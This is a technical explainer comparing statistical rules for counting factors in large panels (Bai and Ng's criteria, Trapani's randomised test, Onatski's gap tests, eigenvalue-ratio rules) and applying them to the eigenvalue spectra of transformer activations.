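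In 2007 Marc Hallin and Roman Liška proposed choosing c from the data, for a related model in which factors can also act on the series with a delay. Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso (2007), in *A Robust Criterion for Determining the Number of Static Factors*, adapted the idea to Bai and Ng's criteria because the original versions sometimes gave no clear answer. On a panel of 89 stock return series, those versions returned the bound when it was high. When it was low, the IC criteria gave two factors and the PC criteria gave between seven and fourteen.

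Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a generous kmax and a range of values for c, starting at zero.
2. Draw random subsets of the series of increasing size, and if desired shorten the sample of dates too.
3. For each c, compute the estimated number of factors on every subset and the variance of these estimates.
4. Increase c from zero and take the first range of values over which the estimate stays constant and the variance across subsets is zero. Ignore the initial range where the estimate equals kmax.

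In their illustration, with five true factors, c = 1 gives an estimate of four factors, and the estimate varies between subsets. At c = 0.6, the estimate is five and stable.

Raising c raises the implied eigenvalue cut-off, so a long range of c over which the count stays the same corresponds to a wide gap between eigenvalues. In the one-factor example with a million tokens, the count is one for every c between about 0.14 and 5, because no eigenvalue lies between 1.13 and 42. The choice of c hardly matters in this example. It matters most when the spectrum falls smoothly, but then the procedure has no wide gap to find.

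Alessi and colleagues compared the tuned and original criteria on seven simulated designs with up to 15 factors. Tuning clearly helped the PC criteria. For the IC criteria, it lowered the average error in four designs and raised it in three, most of all in the design with the weakest noise. Both versions became less reliable when there were more than five factors. The published version, *Improved penalization for determining the number of factors in approximate factor models* (2010), states in its abstract that tuning generally makes the estimates more reliable, particularly when the noise is large.

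Westerlund and Mishra (2017), in *On the determination of the number of factors using information criteria*, object that the tuning replaces one arbitrary choice with several. The steps above require a researcher to choose the range and spacing of c, the number and sizes of the subsets, and how long a stable range must be to count. Two researchers with the same activations could choose differently and report different numbers of factors.

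*Model selection for factor analysis* compares old and new criteria in extensive simulations and finds it difficult to say which performs best. It recommends using several together, including IC₂, but the number of factors they select differs considerably on two standard macroeconomic data sets, so using several criteria does not settle the number either.

### A stricter version

Bai and Ng (2019), in *Rank regularized estimation of approximate factor models*, describe their earlier criteria as too liberal when some factors are weak or the data contain outliers. Their revision shrinks each component before scoring it. Let dⱼ² be the share of the total variance along direction j, so that dⱼ is a rescaled singular value. The new score is

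ln(1 − Σ (dⱼ − τ)²) + k·g(N,T), with the sum over j from 1 to k

where a component with dⱼ below τ contributes nothing to the sum. With τ = 0, this is the original criterion up to a constant. Bai and Ng set τ to 0.05. A component with 16 percent of the variance then counts as 12.25 percent, one with 4 percent counts as 2.25 percent, and any with less than 0.25 percent counts as zero.

In one simulation with five factors and N = T = 100, Bai and Ng added large outliers to 3 percent of the dates in a tenth of the series. The original criterion gave an average estimate of 6.81 factors, and the new one gave 5.00. In another simulation, two of the five factors were very weak, and without outliers the average estimate was about four for the original criterion and three for the new one. Bai and Ng acknowledge that the true number is five, and leave the user to decide whether to count every factor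 or only the substantial ones.

The difference is also large on real data. In 676 months of US macroeconomic series, the count fell from eight to three. All eight components were well above the 0.25 percent floor. The fourth explained 6.0 percent of the variance, but shrinkage reduced this to 3.8 percent, too little to offset the ordinary penalty.

At N = 4,096 and a million tokens, the penalty is about 0.002, so the first direction counts only if (d₁ − 0.05)² exceeds that. This means d₁ must be above 0.095, so the direction must account for about 0.9 percent of the total variance, or 37 times the average eigenvalue. The factor with a loading of 0.1 on every coordinate, at about 42 times the average, would only just count. Lowering τ to 0.02 would reduce the cut-off to about 17 times the average. Bai and Ng give no rule for choosing τ and leave users to judge how small a factor is worth keeping.

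## How does a test for a diverging eigenvalue work?

A hypothesis test can replace the penalty and its free constant. *A randomised sequential procedure to determine the number of factors* (Trapani, 2017) proposes testing one eigenvalue at a time. The procedure still has an implied cut-off that depends on several settings the researcher chooses.

### The hypotheses

For the p-th largest population eigenvalue, the two hypotheses are:

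- Null: the eigenvalue grows in proportion to N.
- Alternative: the eigenvalue stays bounded as N grows.

Unlike Johnstone's test, where the null is pure noise and a researcher needs evidence to claim a spike, this test takes the existence of the p-th factor as its null. A researcher therefore counts the factor even if the evidence is inconclusive, and stops counting only when the test rejects the null.

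The test relies on Trapani's proof that a sample eigenvalue differs from its population value by at most the order of N/√T, apart from logarithmic terms. This error is small compared with a factor's eigenvalue, which is of order N, but it can be much larger than a bounded eigenvalue. The proof assumes slightly more than four finite moments and limited dependence between dates. It doesn't require independent or normally distributed data, or restrict the ratio of N to T.

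### From an eigenvalue to a test statistic

The first step transforms the sample eigenvalue λₚ:

φ = exp(N^(−δ) · λₚ / λ̄)

Here λ̄ is the average of all N sample eigenvalues, so rescaling the data has no effect. The exponent δ depends on the shape of the panel, and Trapani's simulations use

- δ = 0.01 if ln N / ln T is at most 1/2
- δ = 1.01 · (1 − ln T / (2 ln N)) otherwise.

In the second case, N^δ equals (N/√T)^1.01, which is of slightly higher order than the estimation error. Dividing by N^δ therefore shrinks both a bounded eigenvalue and its estimation error towards zero, so φ approaches 1. A factor's eigenvalue still grows after the division, and the exponential makes φ grow much faster.

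An exploding quantity has no distribution from which to read a critical value. Trapani therefore adds random numbers whose distribution is known:

1. Draw R independent standard normal numbers and multiply each by √φ.
2. Compute the share of the products that are at or below a value u.
3. Compute ϑ(u) = 2√R · (share − 1/2).
4. Square ϑ(u) and average the squares for u = √2 and u = −√2. The result is the test statistic Θ.

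If φ is huge, √2 and −√2 are both close to zero relative to the spread of the products, so about half the products fall below each. Then ϑ(u) is approximately standard normal, and Θ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If φ is close to 1, about 92 percent of the products fall below √2 and 8 percent below −√2, so Θ grows in proportion to R. Trapani chose √2 because an approximation to the expected gap between the share of products below u and one half is largest at u = √(2φ), which is close to √2 under the alternative, where φ is close to 1.

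In the earlier example, the factor has a loading of 0.1 on all 4,096 coordinates, and there are a million tokens. N^δ is about 4.15. The largest eigenvalue is about 41.5 times the average, so φ is e^10, or about 22,000. With 400 draws, between 201 and 202 products are expected to fall below √2, which gives no reason to reject. The second eigenvalue is at most about 1.12 times the average, so φ is at most about 1.31. At that value, about 357 of the 400 products fall below √2, Θ is around 245, and the test rejects.

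To count factors, the researcher tests the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, drawing new random numbers for each test. The estimate is the number of eigenvalues that pass before the first rejection. Trapani proves that this estimate is consistent if the level of each test shrinks to zero as the panel grows, and sets the level at 0.01/min(N, T).

### The implied cut-off

With N = 4,096 and a million tokens, the significance level is 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 in a million, and the chi-squared critical value is 22.2. Ignoring chance variation in the draws, Θ reaches 22.2 with R = 400 when 61.8 percent of the products fall below √2, which happens at φ = 22.3. The logarithm of 22.3 is 3.10, and multiplying it by 4.15 gives a cut-off of about 13 times the average eigenvalue, or 0.3 percent of the total variance.

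More draws make the test better at detecting small departures from one half, so they raise the cut-off. With 4,096 draws, a share of 53.7 percent is enough to reject, which corresponds to a φ of 234 and a cut-off of about 23 times the average. A researcher can nearly double the cut-off on the same data by drawing more random numbers. The theory requires R to be small compared with the φ of every true factor. For the example factor, whose φ is 22,000, 400 draws easily meet this requirement, but with a million draws the cut-off would exceed 45 times the average and the test would miss the factor.

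The number of tokens matters even more. The table compares the test's cut-off with the cut-off from Bai and Ng's IC₂ at N = 4,096. The IC₂ figures are multiples of the average of the later eigenvalues, and the test's figures are multiples of the average of all the eigenvalues.

| Tokens (T) | IC₂ | Test, 400 draws | Test, 4,096 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16.6 | 207 | 364 |
| 16,384 | 10.4 | 103 | 181 |
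| 1,000,000 | 8.4 | 12.9 | 22.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

With 16,384 tokens, the test would not count the example factor, although its sample eigenvalue of 42 is far above the noise edge of 2.25. The error bound behind δ must hold for many kinds of dependent data, so it is much too cautious for independent noise. With ten million tokens, however, the test is more lenient than IC₂. On a spectrum without a wide gap, the count can therefore rise as a researcher adds text, even if the eigenvalues stay the same.

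The test divides each eigenvalue by the average of all of them, so its cut-off does not fall as the count increases, unlike that of IC₂. With a million tokens and 400 draws, the cut-off is about 13 times the average. At most about 315 of 4,096 eigenvalues can be that large, so the count can hardly exceed 315. Trapani found that averaging only the eigenvalues from the p-th onwards works better when N is larger than T, but N is rarely larger than T for activations.

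A stricter significance level produces more factors, unlike in most tests, where it leads to fewer discoveries. This is because a rejection ends the count, and a stricter level makes rejection less likely. At the usual 5 percent level, the cut-off with 400 draws would be about 20 times the average instead of 13. Trapani acknowledges that the strict level may overstate the number of factors but considers this the more acceptable error.

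Trapani recommends running a separate test before counting, at the 5 percent level and with 200 draws, to check whether there are any factors at all. With these settings, the largest eigenvalue must exceed 17 or 18 times the average to pass. An eigenvalue 15 times the average would therefore count if it were the second largest, but if it were the largest, the estimate would be zero factors.

The cut-offs in the table follow from the printed formulas, which are hard to reconcile with Trapani's own simulations. In the simplest design, the noise is independent and the loadings are normal with mean 1 and variance 1. With three factors and N = T = 100, the second and third eigenvalues are about 14 times the average, below the cut-off of about 36 that the printed settings imply. The procedure should therefore stop after one factor, yet Trapani reports that all the methods perform very well in this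 design, though none was best throughout when noise was correlated across series. The simulations may have used different settings than the printed ones. Anyone who applies the test to activations should first check on simulated data that it recovers a known number of factors.

### What the level means

In an ordinary test, a level of 5 percent means that a researcher who tests many data sets for which the null is true will reject it in 5 percent of them. In Trapani's test, the data are fixed and the randomness comes from random numbers that the researcher draws, so a level of 5 percent means that if many researchers test the same true factor on the same data, 5 percent of them will reject it. He, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Vector or Matrix Factor Model?*, add that these researchers' p-values would be spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.6 for a particular direction is therefore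 no better evidence for a factor than one of 0.2.

A very strict level largely removes this disagreement in clear cases. At a level of 0.01/4,096, only about one researcher in 410,000 would reject a factor with a huge φ. Barigozzi and Trapani give this as the reason their procedure in *Testing for common trends in non-stationary large datasets*, which also uses a shrinking level, avoids the usual problem of randomised tests.

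Their argument applies in the limit, where every φ is either huge or close to 1, but in a finite sample an eigenvalue can be near the cut-off. With a million tokens and 400 draws, a normal approximation suggests that about nine in ten researchers would reject an eigenvalue 12 times the average, and about one in ten would reject an eigenvalue 14 times the average. If several eigenvalues are in this range, researchers with identical activations could report different counts.

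He and colleagues propose a remedy, which they call a strong rule. Each researcher repeats the randomised test S times and records the share of runs that do not reject. For a true factor this share approaches 1 minus the level, and for a bounded eigenvalue it approaches zero. The researcher keeps the factor if the share is at least

1 − α − S^(−1/4)

where α is the level. With Trapani's level and 10,000 runs, at least 90 percent of the runs must not reject. Different researchers will then almost always agree, and the range of uncertain cases shrinks to a nearly fixed cut-off at roughly 14 times the average. He and colleagues suggest using as many runs, and as many draws per run, as there are dates. This default suits economic panels with a few hundred dates, but with a million tokens it would lead to the excessive number of draws described above.

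In tests of this kind, the margin in δ, the number of draws, the values of u and the level together determine a threshold on the eigenvalues, just as the penalty does in an information criterion. He and colleagues also present it as an advantage that these tests avoid arbitrary thresholds, but this is true only in the sense that the threshold isn't stated explicitly.

### Can an eigenvalue be infinite?

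Trapani warns that the question of whether an eigenvalue is infinite is "clearly ill-posed", because any data set has a single, finite N. According to Trapani, the test is meant to judge whether the p-th eigenvalue is large enough for a model with at least p factors to describe the data well.

For activations, a rejection at N = 4,096 therefore shows that the eigenvalue is small relative to the average and to the settings. Whether growth with N is meaningful for a single trained network is a separate question.

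The test counts a factor of intermediate strength in the limit if the factor's eigenvalue grows faster than N^δ, because φ then still diverges. He and colleagues point out that when δ is just a small positive margin, the user's choice of that margin determines which weak factors the test can detect.

### Monitoring for change

The same transformation can help detect a change in the factors while data are still arriving. Barigozzi and Trapani (2018), in *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models*, start from a panel with r factors and track eigenvalue r + 1 in a moving window of m dates. This eigenvalue stays bounded until a new factor appears or the loadings change, and then it grows with N. A change in the loadings has this effect because a window that covers dates before and after the change contains both the old and the new directions.

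The null hypothesis is now that the eigenvalue is bounded, whereas in Trapani's original test it was that the eigenvalue diverges. A single round of randomisation would give a chi-squared statistic only after a change, so Barigozzi and Trapani apply a second round to the output of the first. As long as the factors are stable, the final statistic is approximately chi-squared, with mean 1 and variance 2. Given the data, its values at different dates are independent. The procedure adds up their standardised deviations from 1 and signals a change when the sum crosses a boundary that widens over time.

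In simulations with 100 series and a 5 percent significance level, the procedure raised false alarms in 2 to 5 percent of runs. With one factor and a window of 100 dates, it detected a change in the loadings in 96 percent of runs, with a median delay of about 20 dates. With four factors and a window of 50 dates, it detected no changes, because eigenvalue r + 1 gets smaller as the number of factors, r, increases. On 527 months of US industrial production data from 224 sectors, it signalled a change in August 1983, around the start of a long period of low volatility, and another in March 2008, around the start of the financial crisis.

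For activations, the equivalent would be a stream of text that switches from prose to code. But an alarm would not prove that the factors had changed. Barigozzi and Trapani note that a change in the noise can also trigger one if it affects the covariances between many series, though a bounded change in the variances alone should not.

### Trends and random walks

The original test assumes that the data do not drift. The sum of squares grows like T³ for a series with a linear trend and like T² for a random walk, so both still grow without limit after the usual division by T. In their work on common trends, Barigozzi and Trapani therefore test the eigenvalues of two rescaled matrices, X′X/T³ and X′X/T². The first matrix shows whether any factor has a linear trend. At most one can, because several trending factors can be rotated so that only one has a trend. The second matrix gives the number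 of factors with a trend or a random walk. Trapani's original test, applied to the changes from one date to the next, gives the total number of factors, and subtracting the second matrix's count from this total gives the number of stationary factors.

This scheme requires that the noise contain no random walks, except in a vanishing share of the series. In simulations with N = 50 and T = 100, it wrongly found a linear trend in 17 to 19 percent of runs when the only factor was a random walk. With N = 200 and T = 500, one of the two versions never made this error, but the other still did in 12 percent of runs. Older information criteria for such data always found one random-walk factor, even when there was none.

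### Averaging over u

The trend procedure replaces u = ±√2 with four values, ±0.75 weighted 0.45 each and ±2.4 weighted 0.05 each. The larger values get little weight because they make it easier to reject true factors as well as bounded eigenvalues. Trapani's manuscript already defines the statistic as an average over u, using two equally weighted values, although He and colleagues present averaging as an improvement on Trapani's test. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single value of u, but it still depends on the weights. With 4,096 coordinates, a million tokens, 400 draws and Trapani's level, changing from ±√2 to the four weighted values would lower the cut-off from about 13 times the average to about 10.

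## How do rules based on eigenvalue gaps and ratios work?

Gap and ratio rules compare neighbouring eigenvalues to find where the factors end and the noise begins, whereas information criteria and Trapani's test compare an eigenvalue with an average of the spectrum. Gap and ratio rules formalise Cattell's 1966 scree test, in which a researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the point where the curve flattens.

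### Why the curve flattens

The largest noise eigenvalues lie very close together. In noise of variance 1 with N = 4,096 and T = 16,384, the ten largest sample eigenvalues all fall between about 2.20 and 2.25, far below the factor's eigenvalue of about 42 in the earlier example.

Onatski (2005), in *Determining the Number of Factors from Empirical Distribution of Eigenvalues*, proves that this clustering also occurs when the noise differs in variance across series and is correlated between them. The noise at each date can be almost any linear mixture of independent variables. As N and T grow in a fixed ratio, the largest noise eigenvalues approach a single point, the noise edge, while the factor eigenvalues grow without limit. The proof assumes that the noise is independent across dates.

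### A test based on successive gaps

Johnstone's Tracy-Widom test needs the noise variance. Onatski (2009), in *Testing Hypotheses About the Number of Factors in Large Factor Models*, avoids this by dividing each gap between eigenvalues by the next one. The null hypothesis is that there are k₀ factors, and the alternative is that there are more than k₀ but at most k₁. The statistic is the largest value of

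(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) / (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ₊₂), for k from k₀ + 1 to k₁

Under the null, all these eigenvalues come from noise. The i-th largest noise eigenvalue is approximately m + sWᵢ, where the Wᵢ follow a joint Tracy-Widom law and m and s depend on the unknown noise covariance. Taking the gap between adjacent eigenvalues removes m, and dividing one gap by the next removes s, so one table of critical values works for any noise covariance that the theory allows. If there are more than k₀ factors, the gap between the last factor eigenvalue and the first noise eigenvalue is large, while the next gap, between two noise eigenvalues, is small, so the ratio grows without limit.

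The 2009 test allows factors to act with a delay, and uses the eigenvalues of an estimate of the spectral density matrix at one chosen frequency. *The Tracy-Widom Limit for the Largest Eigenvalues of Singular Complex Wishart Matrices* (Onatski, 2008) describes a version for an ordinary covariance matrix. The researcher splits the dates into two halves and uses them as the real and imaginary parts of a complex data set, to which the limit theory applies. This version assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent across dates, and that the factor eigenvalues grow faster than N^(2/3). At the 5 percent level, the critical value is 4.52 when k₁ − k₀ is 1 and 8.59 when it is 8. According to *Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors* (2022), the 2009 test needs either Gaussian errors or many more dates than series, and activation data can often meet the second condition.

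Onatski applied the 2008 version to monthly returns on 972 US stocks, allowing for at most seven factors. The first six eigenvalues were 3.99, 1.16, 0.76, 0.66, 0.50 and 0.48. The test rejected zero, one, two and three factors but not four, five or six, so Onatski reported a 95 percent confidence set of four to six factors.

All four rejections come from a single ratio, 12.73 at k = 4, which is large mainly because the fifth and sixth eigenvalues are almost equal, making the denominator tiny. With an upper bound of three factors instead of seven, the test would reject the hypothesis of zero factors but not the hypothesis of one, using the same table of critical values. Onatski also cautions that stock returns are not Gaussian, and that none of the ratios between neighbouring eigenvalues is large, although the theory requires a wide separation after the last factor.

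### Two estimators with one title

Onatski's 2005 working paper and the article published in 2010 have the same title but use different rules. The 2005 rule estimates the noise edge and counts the eigenvalues above it. Near the edge u, the density of noise eigenvalues is proportional to √(u − x), so the number of eigenvalues between x and u is proportional to (u − x)^(3/2). The j-th noise eigenvalue is therefore at a distance from u proportional to j^(2/3). An eigenvalue twice as far down the list is 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times as far from the edge. Two eigenvalues are enough to solve for u:

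û = w·λₖₘₐₓ₊₁ + (1 − w)·λ₂ₖₘₐₓ₊₁, with w = 2^(2/3) / (2^(2/3) − 1) ≈ 2.70

The estimate is the number of eigenvalues above (1 + δ)û, where δ is a small markup. In simulations, Onatski set kmax to 1.55m^(2/5), where m is the smaller dimension, and tried markups including 1/√m. For N = 4,096 and a million tokens, kmax is 43 and the 1/√m markup is 1.6 percent. If the noise has equal variance, the cut-off is about 1.15 times that variance, compared with 8.4 times the average later eigenvalue for IC₂.

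This threshold is almost as low as the cut-off of a pure noise test, but it adapts to the data. For the earlier coordinates with variances between 0.8 and 1.2, a threshold extrapolated from the data should fall near their true noise edge, about 1.26 at a million tokens. The test should then count few or no eigenvalues instead of several hundred. Onatski warns that the method fails if a few combinations of variables account for a disproportionate part of the noise, because they then look like factors.

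The low cut-off helps with weak factors. One set of simulations had five factors, 1,000 series and 60 dates, and the noise had four times the combined variance of the factors. The average estimate was 5.00 for Onatski's rule and 0.37 for IC₂. Neither approach worked when the noise was correlated across both series and dates. With 200 series, 60 dates and equal variance in factors and noise, Bai and Ng's criteria always returned the maximum allowed, eight, and the versions of Onatski's rule averaged between 1.4 and 2.3.

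The 2010 rule uses gaps. As den Reijer, Jacobs and Otter (2021), in *A criterion for the number of factors*, state it, the estimate is the largest k up to kmax for which

λₖ − λₖ₊₁ ≥ δ

where a regression on the eigenvalues themselves sets δ. Here δ is a minimum gap, whereas in 2005 it was a percentage. The abstract of Onatski (2010) fits this formula: the estimator separates the growing eigenvalues from the cluster and counts them. But the introduction of den Reijer and colleagues' paper describes the 2010 threshold as slightly larger than eigenvalue r + 1, which fits the 2005 rule better. Anyone who reports an "Onatski estimate" should therefore give the formula.

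The results also differ between versions. The March 2005 text finds eight factors in US stock returns, where Bai and Ng's preferred criteria give three to six. In 2008 Onatski cited the earlier estimate as two. The confidence set of four to six, from a somewhat different sample of stocks, contains neither eight nor two.

Den Reijer and colleagues propose a gap threshold that depends only on the size of the panel and on k. With the eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1, the gap after eigenvalue k must be at least 1/((k + 1)H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The rule doesn't require a kmax. But at N = 4,096, the first gap would have to be about 230 times the average eigenvalue, so the rule would miss the example factor at 42.

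### The eigenvalue ratio and the growth ratio

In 2013 Seung Ahn and Alex Horenstein proposed two rules that need no threshold. The eigenvalue ratio is

ER(k) = λₖ / λₖ₊₁

and the estimate is the k between 1 and kmax with the largest ratio. Two neighbouring factor eigenvalues should have a moderate ratio, as should two neighbouring noise eigenvalues, but at k = r a large number is divided by a small one.

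The growth ratio uses the residual variance V(k) from the information criteria:

GR(k) = ln[V(k − 1)/V(k)] / ln[V(k)/V(k + 1)]

The growth ratio's numerator is the fall in ln V that Bai and Ng compare with their penalty. Ahn and Horenstein divide this by the fall from the next component, so their rule has no free constant.

*Eigenvalue Ratio Estimators for the Number of Dynamic Factors* (Cavicchioli, Forni and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which such rules are consistent. All factor eigenvalues must grow in proportion to N, and the noise eigenvalues within the search range must stay between two positive constants. The factor eigenvalues must grow at the same rate because the ratio of a first eigenvalue of order N to a second of order √N would grow without limit, just like the ratio of the last factor eigenvalue to the first noise eigenvalue. The proof also requires N/√T to approach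 zero, and for N = 4,096, √T does not even reach N until about 17 million tokens. In the paper's simulations, however, the rules also worked with fewer dates (T) than series (N).

As written, neither ratio can give an estimate of zero factors. Ahn and Horenstein allow for zero by adding an artificial eigenvalue before the first, but Cavicchioli and colleagues point out that the size of this added eigenvalue is another constant to calibrate.

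The reliability of the ratio rules also depends on kmax. Den Reijer and colleagues simulated three factors with noise correlated across series and dates, a design that Ahn and Horenstein had used. In small samples, raising kmax from 8 to 20 made both ratios much less reliable, because eigenvalues far down the list are so small that slight changes in them change the ratio a lot. With weaker factors, or with five of them, the ratio rules did somewhat better than the alternatives as long as kmax was 8.

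### How a dominant factor hides moderate ones

Suppose a covariance matrix has ten eigenvalues:

10, 8, 6, 1.30, 1.20, 1.11, 1.03, 0.96, 0.90, 0.85

The break after the third eigenvalue is obvious, and with kmax = 4 every rule gives three factors. The 2005 rule extrapolates from the fifth and ninth eigenvalues to get a threshold of û = 1.71, and three eigenvalues are larger. The 2010 rule returns three for any δ between 0.10 and 4.7. The gap-ratio test rejects zero, one and two factors because the ratio at k = 3 is 47, but it does not reject three.

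A second spectrum differs only in its first eigenvalue, which is 80 instead of 10. The next table gives the ratios for both spectra. The last column is the ratio of successive gaps from Onatski's test. Cavicchioli and colleagues use this ratio as an estimator by choosing the k where it is largest.

| k | Eigenvalue ratio | Growth ratio | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, if λ₁ = 10 | 1.25 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
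| 1, if λ₁ = 80 | 10.0 | 3.32 | 36 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 4.62 | 3.07 | 47 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.1 |

With the larger first eigenvalue, the eigenvalue ratio and the growth ratio peak at k = 1 and so give one factor. The second and third eigenvalues are as far above the noise as before, but a rule that picks the largest ratio doesn't count any factors after it. The eigenvalue ratio switches from three factors to one when λ₁ passes 37, the growth ratio at 69 and the gap ratio at 102. Onatski's test and both of Onatski's estimators still give three, because a larger first eigenvalue does not affect how they treat the others.

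The same can happen at the scale of a language model. With N = 4,096, a million tokens and noise of variance 1, the ratio after two factors with eigenvalues of 42 is 42/1.13, or about 37. A third factor with an eigenvalue above roughly 1,560, about 27 percent of the total variance, would have a larger ratio. The ratio rule would then count only that factor, while IC₂ would count all three.

A dominant eigenvalue can appear even if no factor is more important than the others. Brown described this in 1989 for stock returns, and Onatski calls it the "single factor illusion". If three factors of equal variance have independent loadings with mean 1 and variance 1, the loadings' shared mean makes the largest factor eigenvalue about four times each of the other two. To reduce this effect, Ahn and Horenstein subtract each date's average across series as well as each series' average over time.

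For activations, the extra step subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates from every coordinate in that vector. This removes only the direction in which all coordinates rise equally, so a dominant factor with loadings of both signs would remain. It also makes the smallest eigenvalue exactly zero and the last eigenvalue ratio infinite, so kmax must be set well below the number of eigenvalues.

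Simulations by Cavicchioli and colleagues show the same trade-off. The gap ratio found the correct number of factors more often than the eigenvalue ratio when factors differed widely in variance, and less often when their variances were similar. The growth ratio's success rate was always within 0.3 percentage points of the eigenvalue ratio's. On 111 US macroeconomic series, both of Ahn and Horenstein's rules gave two factors and the gap ratio gave eight.

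Den Reijer and colleagues found a similar spread in a later version of such data, with 128 series and 725 months. Their own rule gave one factor, both of Ahn and Horenstein's rules gave two, Onatski's gave five and one of Bai and Ng's criteria gave eight. The rules may disagree partly because there is no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (2019) finds that a continuum of eigenvalues describes economic data much better than a division into large and small ones.

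## What do activation spectra look like, and how many directions does each rule find?

Factor tests work best when there is a clear gap between a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Published measurements suggest that activation spectra instead fall smoothly, roughly as a power law with the j-th eigenvalue proportional to j^(−α).

### The measured decay

Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (2025), found exponents α below 1 that rose gradually across layers and with fine-tuning. If α is 0.8, the tenth eigenvalue is 16 percent of the first and the thousandth is 0.4 percent.

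Their second study, *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026), describes the measurement in more detail. It covers models with 12, 36 and 48 layers and 768 to 1,600 coordinates, trained on English web text. For most of the 12-layer models, the covariance matrix comes from 512 sequences of 65,536 tokens, or about 34 million activation vectors, so sampling error is tiny. In its plots, the final-layer exponents early in training range from about 0.6 to just over 1.0.

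These exponents describe only part of each spectrum. Liu and colleagues fit α over eigenvalues 100 to 200 in the smallest models and 400 to 800 in the largest, because they regard the earlier eigenvalues as features the model has already learned. Most factor rules depend heavily on those earlier eigenvalues.

The spectrum also depends on how the model was trained. Models trained to the same loss with different batch sizes had clearly different spectra, while repeating one run with two new random seeds changed the spectrum very little. Models that predict text equally well can therefore give different factor counts.

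### Published counts

Other researchers reduce the spectrum to a single number. Wang and colleagues use the entropy-based effective rank, and Venkatesh and Kurapath count values above a fixed cutoff of 0.01. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and activations | Sample | Source | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream, layers 7, 15 and 23 | 10 million tokens | Wang and colleagues | 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634 of 4,096 |
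| Llama-3.1-8B, attention output, same layers | 10 million tokens | Wang and colleagues | 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654 of 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B, residual stream, middle layer, Chinese text | 10 million tokens | Wang and colleagues | 3,140 of 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B, residual stream, middle layer, code | 10 million tokens | Wang and colleagues | 2,000 of 4,096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, residual stream, three depths | 200 prompts | Venkatesh and Kurapath | 57, 59 and 63 of 4,096 |
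| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, residual stream, three depths | 200 prompts | Venkatesh and Kurapath | 139, 127 and 116 of 2,048 |

In summary, Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of about 90 percent of the width for residual streams and 60 percent for attention outputs. The Llama figures fit this summary, but some of their other results do not. For Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank (2,000) than the attention output (2,410). The same is true for Qwen3-4B (990 and 1,122).

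Sampling error does not explain any of this. Wang and colleagues repeated their measurement of the effective rank of Llama's layer-15 attention output on five separate sets of 10 million tokens, and got a mean of 2,523.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their main figure for the same layer is 2,506, about 40 standard deviations lower, so even small differences in procedure matter more than the choice of sample.

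### One spectrum, six dimensions

Much of the disagreement between published counts comes from the formulas. Suppose 4,096 eigenvalues follow j^(−0.8) exactly, starting at 1. Their sum is about 21.95 and their average is 0.00536. The largest is 187 times the average, but it accounts for only 4.6 percent of the variance. The usual summaries give very different dimensions for this spectrum:

| Summary | Dimension |
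|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 212 |
| Eigenvalues above 1 percent of the largest | 316 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1,324 |
| Components that explain 90 percent of the variance | 2,654 |
| Entropy-based effective rank, from singular values | 3,548 |
| Singular values above 1 percent of the largest | 4,096 |

The two effective ranks use the same entropy formula, but Wang and colleagues apply it to singular values, while Liu and colleagues apply it to eigenvalues. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a study of activations inside MLP blocks, also uses eigenvalues. Using eigenvalues gives the leading directions much more weight, so a difference in effective rank between these papers may come from the definition rather than the models.

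The table also shows that a steep spectrum can have an effective rank near 90 percent. A power law with α = 0.75 has an effective rank of 3,629, which is within the range that Wang and colleagues found in Llama's residual stream. Llama's spectrum may not follow a power law, since many other shapes give the same value.

A small sample also lowers the participation ratio. With 200 vectors, the approximation from Chun and colleagues would reduce it from 212 to about 103. But the small sample alone does not explain the 57 to 63 directions that Venkatesh and Kurapath report. In a sample of 200 vectors from the power-law spectrum, all 199 non-zero eigenvalues should exceed 1 percent of the largest, because the variance of thousands of smaller directions adds to them.

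Their prompts may vary much less than ordinary text, or the cut may be responsible. Venkatesh and Kurapath define the cut as an absolute value of 0.01 in one appendix and as 1 percent of the largest singular value in another. With an absolute cut, multiplying every activation by ten could raise the count without changing their geometry. The higher counts for Qwen could then partly reflect larger activations.

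### Every rule on the same spectrum

The factor rules disagree even more. The next table shows their results for the j^(−0.8) spectrum with N = 4,096 and T = one million, treating the sample eigenvalues as exact. The spectrum has no gap, so there is no correct number of factors to judge the rules against.

| Rule | Setting | Count | What determines the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onatski's gap-ratio test | 5 percent level | 0 | No gap is much larger than the next |
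| Den Reijer and colleagues' gap threshold | None | 0 | Every gap is too small a share of the variance |
| Eigenvalue ratio and growth ratio | Any kmax | 1 | The steepest relative drop is always the first |
| Bai and Ng's stricter criterion | τ = 0.05 | 7 | The minimum share of variance set by τ |
| Onatski's 2005 threshold | kmax = 8, 43 or 100 | 4, 21 or 50 | About half of kmax |
| Trapani's test | 4,096 or 400 draws | 13 or 28 | The number of draws and tokens |
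| Bai and Ng's IC₂ | kmax from 83 to 4,092 | 83 | The size of the penalty |
| Noise edge, σ² from the mean | None | 590 | Eigenvalues well above average |
| Noise edge, σ² from the median | None | 1,754 | Eigenvalues well above the median |

The ratio rules return 1 for any power law, because the ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues, (1 + 1/k)^α, is largest at k = 1 whatever the exponent. Here the first ratio is 1.74 and the second is 1.38. The consistency proof in *High dimensional matrix estimation through elliptical factor models* (2025) assumes that the factor eigenvalues and the remaining eigenvalues have different orders of magnitude. A power law has no such division, so a count of 1 is not evidence of a single dominant factor.

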